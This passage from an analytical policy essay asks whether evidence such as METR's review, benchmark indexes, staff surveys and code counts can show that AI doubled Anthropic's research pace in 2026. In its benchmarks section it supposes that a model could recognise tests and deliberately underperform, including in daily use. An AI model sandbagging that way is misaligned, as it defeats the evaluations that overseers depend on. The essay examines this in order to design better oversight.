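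Better figures on false alarms would also help. OpenAI's account of where its chips went in August is a start, but it covers only one week of one kind of training. After each pause, a developer could publish how far its releases slipped, which safety projects stopped and how many serious flaws it fixed. Rivals' release dates would show whether they gained on the developer.

None of this would show how bad an intelligence explosion would be, but it could narrow the disagreement about how likely one is. In the example above, that disagreement moved the break-even probability from 8 to 25 percent. A trial that found a gain of 3 percent per point would suggest that the loop was well short of sustaining itself. If the gain were 20 percent per point and other bottlenecks looked weak, it would be much harder to argue that a false alarm does as much harm as a miss.

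## Whether the evidence can settle a crossing, tested on Anthropic in 2026

A break-even point is useful only to a certifier who can say how likely a crossing is. Anthropic's record in 2026 shows how hard that is, even for people who can see the company's private data. Anthropic judged its own pace of research several times that year. METR reviewed two of those judgments and then made its own estimate.

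### February: a survey of 16 employees

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research was very low. It relied mainly on the survey in which, after follow-up questions, none of 16 employees expected the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. In its original review, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, and that it would probably have disagreed with the claim on the report's evidence alone.

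METR thought the survey revealed little about the level of risk. It had few respondents and coarse answer options, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Even if everyone answers carefully, when 16 people chosen at random from a large staff all say no, up to 17 percent of the staff could still say yes, at 95 percent confidence. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, a mistake that hardly changed the result but favoured Anthropic's conclusion.

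METR's other objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A company can double its pace of research while keeping every researcher, if each of them gets much more done. By November, METR had found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by making its researchers more productive.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. METR's evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated research in any of them. The lack of reports is some evidence because thousands of outsiders could use the model, so it would be almost no evidence about a model that Anthropic kept internal, and those were the models that mattered by the autumn.

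### August and September: faster, but not twice as fast

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on August 14, covering the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic now believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but had not doubled its speed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity specialists, notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction. The company's best tests had become saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them.

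Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had causes other than AI, but believed AI had since been a key factor in keeping the pace up. METR read the unredacted report and calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97.

The public statement was accurate, but a reader could just as easily have taken "less than a factor of 2" to mean 1.2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Publishing the number would have avoided the problem. The public had only Anthropic's wording for the twelve weeks before METR's review came out on November 5.

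In September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. The card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, who also cites a figure of about 1.7 from the card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models. Anthropic's scaling policy requires only that AI's part in a doubling be plausible, which is a lower bar than attribution. A company that was sure its pace had doubled, but unsure why, could truthfully report no AI-attributable doubling and still have met that part of the threshold.

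### November: eleven weeks inside the company

METR worked with Anthropic's data from mid-August to late October. Mowshowitz quotes its list of what it could see, which included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models;
- the history of improvements in training efficiency;
- computing power by type of training;
- staff numbers, and which staff had contributed to which advances;
- spending on AI agents;
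- internal surveys, and about 15 interviews.

METR's main public figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Three of the models were unreleased, and The Indian Express reports that their training finished between July and October. The estimate had been about 1.7 without them, so outsiders who tracked only public models would have seen a smaller change.

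The result depends on where the break in the trend is placed. In April, Anthropic had run a similar analysis of its models up to Claude Mythos Preview. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With a break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of more than four. METR had several more models after the break, which makes its estimate steadier, but its alternative analyses still gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When it included other laboratories' models, the speed-up was 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models were.

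The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4, but by a different route. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for that jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the index scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. METR also says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Ord's objection therefore weakens the case based on the public evidence, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can tell how much it weakens the case based on the redacted evidence.

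METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR didn't think they could explain why it lasted. The timing was consistent with AI being a cause, since the pace picked up around when Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up by October 2026, although it thought other causes had played a large role in late 2025. Most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent estimate is redacted.

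METR had given Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything it had not already made public. METR could say what sort of data it had seen and whether a conclusion depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and, as ETV Bharat quotes him, could hand others "a roadmap" for going faster. If the details would help rivals speed up, publishing them could bring on the danger the threshold is meant to warn of. But withholding them makes an exaggerated finding harder to check, as well as an understated one.

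### What Anthropic declared

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so it had to describe its risks to investors. In a filing on October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it declared the threshold met, relying on forecasts and its overall rate of progress instead of its current models. According to Zinner, it also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as past the threshold.

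A day earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and written in the system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's expected pace.

The share sale gave Anthropic two reasons to declare a crossing. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company proposed a price that would value it at up to $1.02 trillion, and some investors would pay more for a developer whose AI was speeding up its own research. American securities law also lets investors sue over a prospectus that leaves out an important risk, so a cautious lawyer would favour declaring too. Neither motive is much evidence of whether the pace had doubled. The filing's agreement with METR is better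 evidence, but it isn't independent, because both worked from Anthropic's data.

Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not describe them because of Anthropic's redactions. Outsiders were therefore least able to check the finding that finally counted as a crossing.

### How likely was a doubling?

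METR gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the index speed-up. Because a speed-up is a ratio, it is reasonable to treat the estimate as log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of (ln 2.8 − ln 1.5) / 3.92, or about 0.16. The centre is less clear, because METR's best estimate is 1.9 but the midpoint of the interval on a logarithmic scale is √(1.5 × 2.8), or about 2.05. The chance that the speed-up exceeds 2 is 37 percent with a centre of 1.9 and 56 percent with a centre of 2.05.

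If METR's figure of 1.97 for the August report was about as uncertain as the later one, the same method gives a 46 percent chance that the pace had already doubled by July. This fits METR's view that a crossing by then was plausible although most of the researchers leaned against it.

These calculations count the whole speed-up, including the part that doesn't come from AI. To find AI's part, a certifier can split 1.9 into two factors that multiply together, about 1.67 from AI and 1.14 from everything else, which gives AI 80 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. At that share, AI's factor reaches 2 only if the whole speed-up reaches about 2.4. The chance of that is between 8 and 17 percent.

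The table applies the four approaches to both quantities. The presumption rows assume that a trigger has already shifted the burden of proof to Anthropic, as Mythos Preview's jump in April would have done if the trigger were set at twice the earlier pace. The last row uses the invented cutoffs from the ladder of responses.

| Rule | Whole speed-up above 2 (37–56%) | AI's part above 2 (8–17%) |
|---|---|---|
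| Positive evidence, 90% sure | No crossing | No crossing |
| Positive evidence, 75% sure | No crossing | No crossing |
| Positive evidence, more likely than not | Depends on the centre | No crossing |
| Presumption, developer must show "no crossing" is more likely than not | Depends on the centre | No crossing |
| Presumption, developer must show "no crossing" with 75% confidence | Crossing | No crossing |
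| Crossing unless ruled out with 95% confidence | Crossing | Crossing |
| Response matched to probability | Notify, admit evaluators, tighten security; slow training only above 50% | Notify and admit evaluators |

A certifier who required 90 percent confidence, or who declared a crossing unless 95 percent sure that none had occurred, would reach the same decision from either column. For certifiers in between, the choice of column can matter more than the standard of proof. A certifier who places the centre at 2.05 should declare a crossing on the balance of probabilities if the whole speed-up counts, but should not declare one even with a cutoff of 20 percent if only AI's part counts.

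Anthropic's wording favours the first column, since AI only has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling. But METR's baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, may not match either of the policy's baselines, which are the expected pace and the fastest extended pace without significant AI contributions. The next table shows how much the choice of baseline could matter.

| What the pace must be double | Speed-up needed over the pre-October pace | Chance that Anthropic reached it |
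|---|---|---|
| The pre-October pace itself | 2.0 | 37–56% |
| The pre-October pace without AI, if AI had already made it 10% faster | 1.8 | 61–77% |
| The fastest extended pace without AI, if that was 20% above the pre-October average | 2.4 | 7–16% |
| Today's pace without AI, if AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up | 2.4 | 8–17% |

The figures of 10 and 20 percent are illustrative but plausible. Anthropic's staff already used AI to write code in 2025, which supports the second row. Anthropic also thought its pace had risen that year for other reasons, which supports the third row if the rise lasted three model generations. Small disagreements about a period that ended more than a year ago can therefore move the probability from about 10 percent to more than 70 percent.

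Counting expected progress, rather than only progress already made, can have as large an effect. Suppose Anthropic expected a speed-up of 2.3 by the spring of 2027, with a 95 percent range of 1.4 to 3.8. Its estimate would be less certain than METR's, but the chance of a doubling would be about 71 percent. A certifier who may count expected progress can therefore be more confident in declaring a crossing even though the evidence is weaker.

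### What the interval leaves out

METR's interval shows how much the estimate would vary if its way of analysing the scores were right, but it doesn't cover the possibility that another analysis is better. If the estimate of 1.4, which includes other laboratories, had a similar spread, the chance of a doubling would be about 1 percent. A certifier who gave that analysis 30 percent of the weight and METR's main analysis 70 percent would put the chance between 27 and 40 percent.

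A certifier's prior beliefs also matter. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Suppose a certifier initially guessed 1.2, with about a two-thirds chance that the true value was within roughly 20 percent of that. Combining this guess with METR's interval gives an estimate of about 1.6 and a 3 percent chance of a doubling. Even a "cannot rule it out" rule with a 95 percent standard would then clear Anthropic.

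Greenblatt changed his mind by much more than this and, according to Rodriguez, said he had been seriously wrong. He could reasonably have given his earlier guess little weight, or METR's private evidence a lot. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from its report and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. A certifier should publish its starting estimate, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a finding comes from new evidence or old opinions.

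### Benchmarks

Benchmark scores are the easiest evidence to check, but they can understate or overstate progress. Scores rise more slowly as models approach the top of a test, even if their ability doesn't, so an index with many saturated tests understates the latest progress. Rodriguez notes that growth in AI's maths scores has not sped up much, even though AI now helps solve problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades. Training on tasks that resemble the tests makes scores overstate progress. METR limited its claim to "well-specified tasks", which have a clear right answer. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's models have improved as quickly at deciding which experiments are worth running.

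A low score used to be good evidence that a single model was far below a threshold, but it is weaker evidence if the model can recognise a test and hold back. Suppose a test correctly classifies 95 percent of capable models and 95 percent of incapable ones. A certifier who starts at even odds and sees a low score can put the chance that the model is capable at 5 percent. If one capable model in ten deliberately fails, the chance is 13 percent. Even a test that made no other errors would lower it only to 9 percent, so no low score would meet a 95 percent standard for ruling out a crossing.

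Hidden underperformance would also distort a measure of a company's pace by making its newest models look weaker than they are. This matters less when researchers use those models every day, because they would notice abilities the tests missed. But a model that held back on tests might also hold back in daily use.

### What researchers say about their own speed

METR ran the best-known test of whether people can judge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with AI.

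In newer data that METR (2026) published in February, developers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took about 4 percent less. However, some developers kept certain tasks out of the trial because they no longer wanted to do them without AI. These probably included the tasks on which AI helped most, so the trial likely understated the benefit. The first result therefore shows that people can misjudge the effect of AI, but not that AI still slows them down.

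In May, METR (2026) reported a survey of people who use AI at work. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR measured value. METR expected this gap, because AI lets people finish many more tasks that were not worth doing before. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR had tentative reasons to think even these estimates were too high.

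Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains. Those using its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from interviews and informal Slack polls, which enthusiasts may be more likely to answer.

A twelvefold gain for researchers and a 1.67-fold gain for the company could both be right if experiments also need scarce computing power. In a common economic model, the pace of research rises with researchers' productivity raised to some power below 1. If that power is about 0.2, a twelvefold gain in productivity makes research 1.67 times as fast, and if it is 0.5, about 3.5 times as fast. So the self-reports can't show whether the pace has doubled unless the certifier knows how tightly computing power limits research, and METR was not confident in its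 own assessment of the bottlenecks.

The trend in the answers may be more informative than their size. If people exaggerate by a similar factor each time, a doubling of the average answer in a few months is evidence of a real increase. But the answers involved different models and perhaps different people, so a certifier would want to ask the same staff the same question every month.

### Counting code

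Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to infer researchers' productivity from the amount of code they produce. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and applied several standard economic models. Under all of them, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' productivity. He noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

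The models work because coding is only one part of research. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the day coding and half on everything else, and needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could do at most twice as much research, and could use at most twice as much code. If people are writing eight times as much code, either they have found ways to substitute code for other work or they are writing much more than they need. Kwa's assumption about quality rules out the second explanation, but a reader who replied to Kwa thought that explanation fitted their own experience, since their team now tested more ideas in code but found good ones about as often as before.

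More recent figures also make code output look like a poor guide to the pace of research. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic engineers' average daily code output in the third quarter was 45 times its 2024 level. This figure and the earlier one use different baselines and may count different people, but output appears to have risen several times over in about a quarter. Nothing in METR's findings suggests that the pace of capabilities progress rose as much. If code output can rise that much with little change in pace, it can't serve as a threshold for a doubling of that pace.

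The share of research that Claude leads under human supervision is more cautious evidence. It rose from almost nothing early in the year to about a quarter by August. If AI did that quarter instantly, research would go 1.33 times as fast. To reach AI's estimated factor of 1.67, it would also have to make the work that people still lead go about 1.25 times as fast. Anthropic told METR that most of the gain came from assistance, not from work that AI did alone, which suggests that the quarter Claude leads saves less time than this calculation assumes. A share of a quarter is consistent with a factor of 1.67, but also with 1.4.

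### How much more data would it take?

The index can already settle some cases. With an uncertainty like METR's, a certifier could be 95 percent sure of a doubling if the estimate were above about 2.6, and 95 percent sure that there was no doubling if it were below about 1.5. Anthropic's estimate fell near the middle of the range between these values, where a certifier could not be 95 percent sure either way.

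Waiting for more scores would narrow that range slowly. To be 95 percent sure that a true speed-up of 1.9 was below 2, a certifier would need an estimate about five times as precise as METR's. The error in a trend line shrinks quickly as the line gets longer, so about three years of data after the break might be enough, compared with METR's one year. That assumes the pace stays constant for three years and that the certifier knows the earlier pace exactly. If AI research is accelerating, the certifier would get the answer long after it was useful.

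New scores could settle much sooner whether progress is 1.4 times or twice the old pace. The old pace was 15.5 points a year, so Anthropic's next models should gain about 11 points in six months at 1.4 times that pace, and 15.5 at twice. Ord's interpretation implies the lower figure unless another much larger training run causes a jump. A certifier could ask both sides to record their forecasts in advance, along with the size of the training runs they expect. Anthropic already makes forecasts for its future models. It could give them to an outside evaluator on the day it makes them, and the evaluator could later publish the errors without revealing the methods.

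Measuring AI's share requires an experiment, because scores alone can't separate AI's effect from everything else. METR's follow-up trial showed that few researchers would agree to work without AI for months, but they might accept a year-old model on some projects. If Anthropic chose those projects at random, and completion times for similar projects typically varied by a factor of about two, 130 projects in each group would be enough to measure the difference in completion time between the old and current models to within about 20 percent. The experiment would miss gains from running many more projects at once, so a certifier would also have to count finished projects.

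A certifier could track several measures together, since each fails in a different way:

| Measure | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Index score of every internal model, dated by when its training ended | The company's overall pace | Saturated tests lower it; training on similar tasks raises it |
| Time to finish projects with the newest model and with one a year old | AI's part in the pace | Staff may choose easier projects or use the newer model anyway |
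| Computing power spent on experiments that agents designed | How much research AI directs | Agents may run many experiments of little value |
| Share of the improvements in each new model that began as an agent's idea | Whether AI contributes ideas as well as labour | The developer decides who had the idea |
| The same survey question, put to the same staff every month | Changes in how much AI helps | People may exaggerate more as expectations rise |

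Anthropic already collects material for several of these. METR saw its spending on agents, its scores for internal models and its records of which staff had contributed to which advances. It is harder to let someone other than Anthropic interpret the numbers. METR had the access to do that for one company over one autumn, by invitation. Mowshowitz passes on the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the United States Congress subpoena Anthropic, and adds that lawmakers should want to see METR's full report. A committee could read it in private, so rivals would not get the road map that McCandlish fears. But the information would still date from October, when the newest model in METR's data had just finished training.
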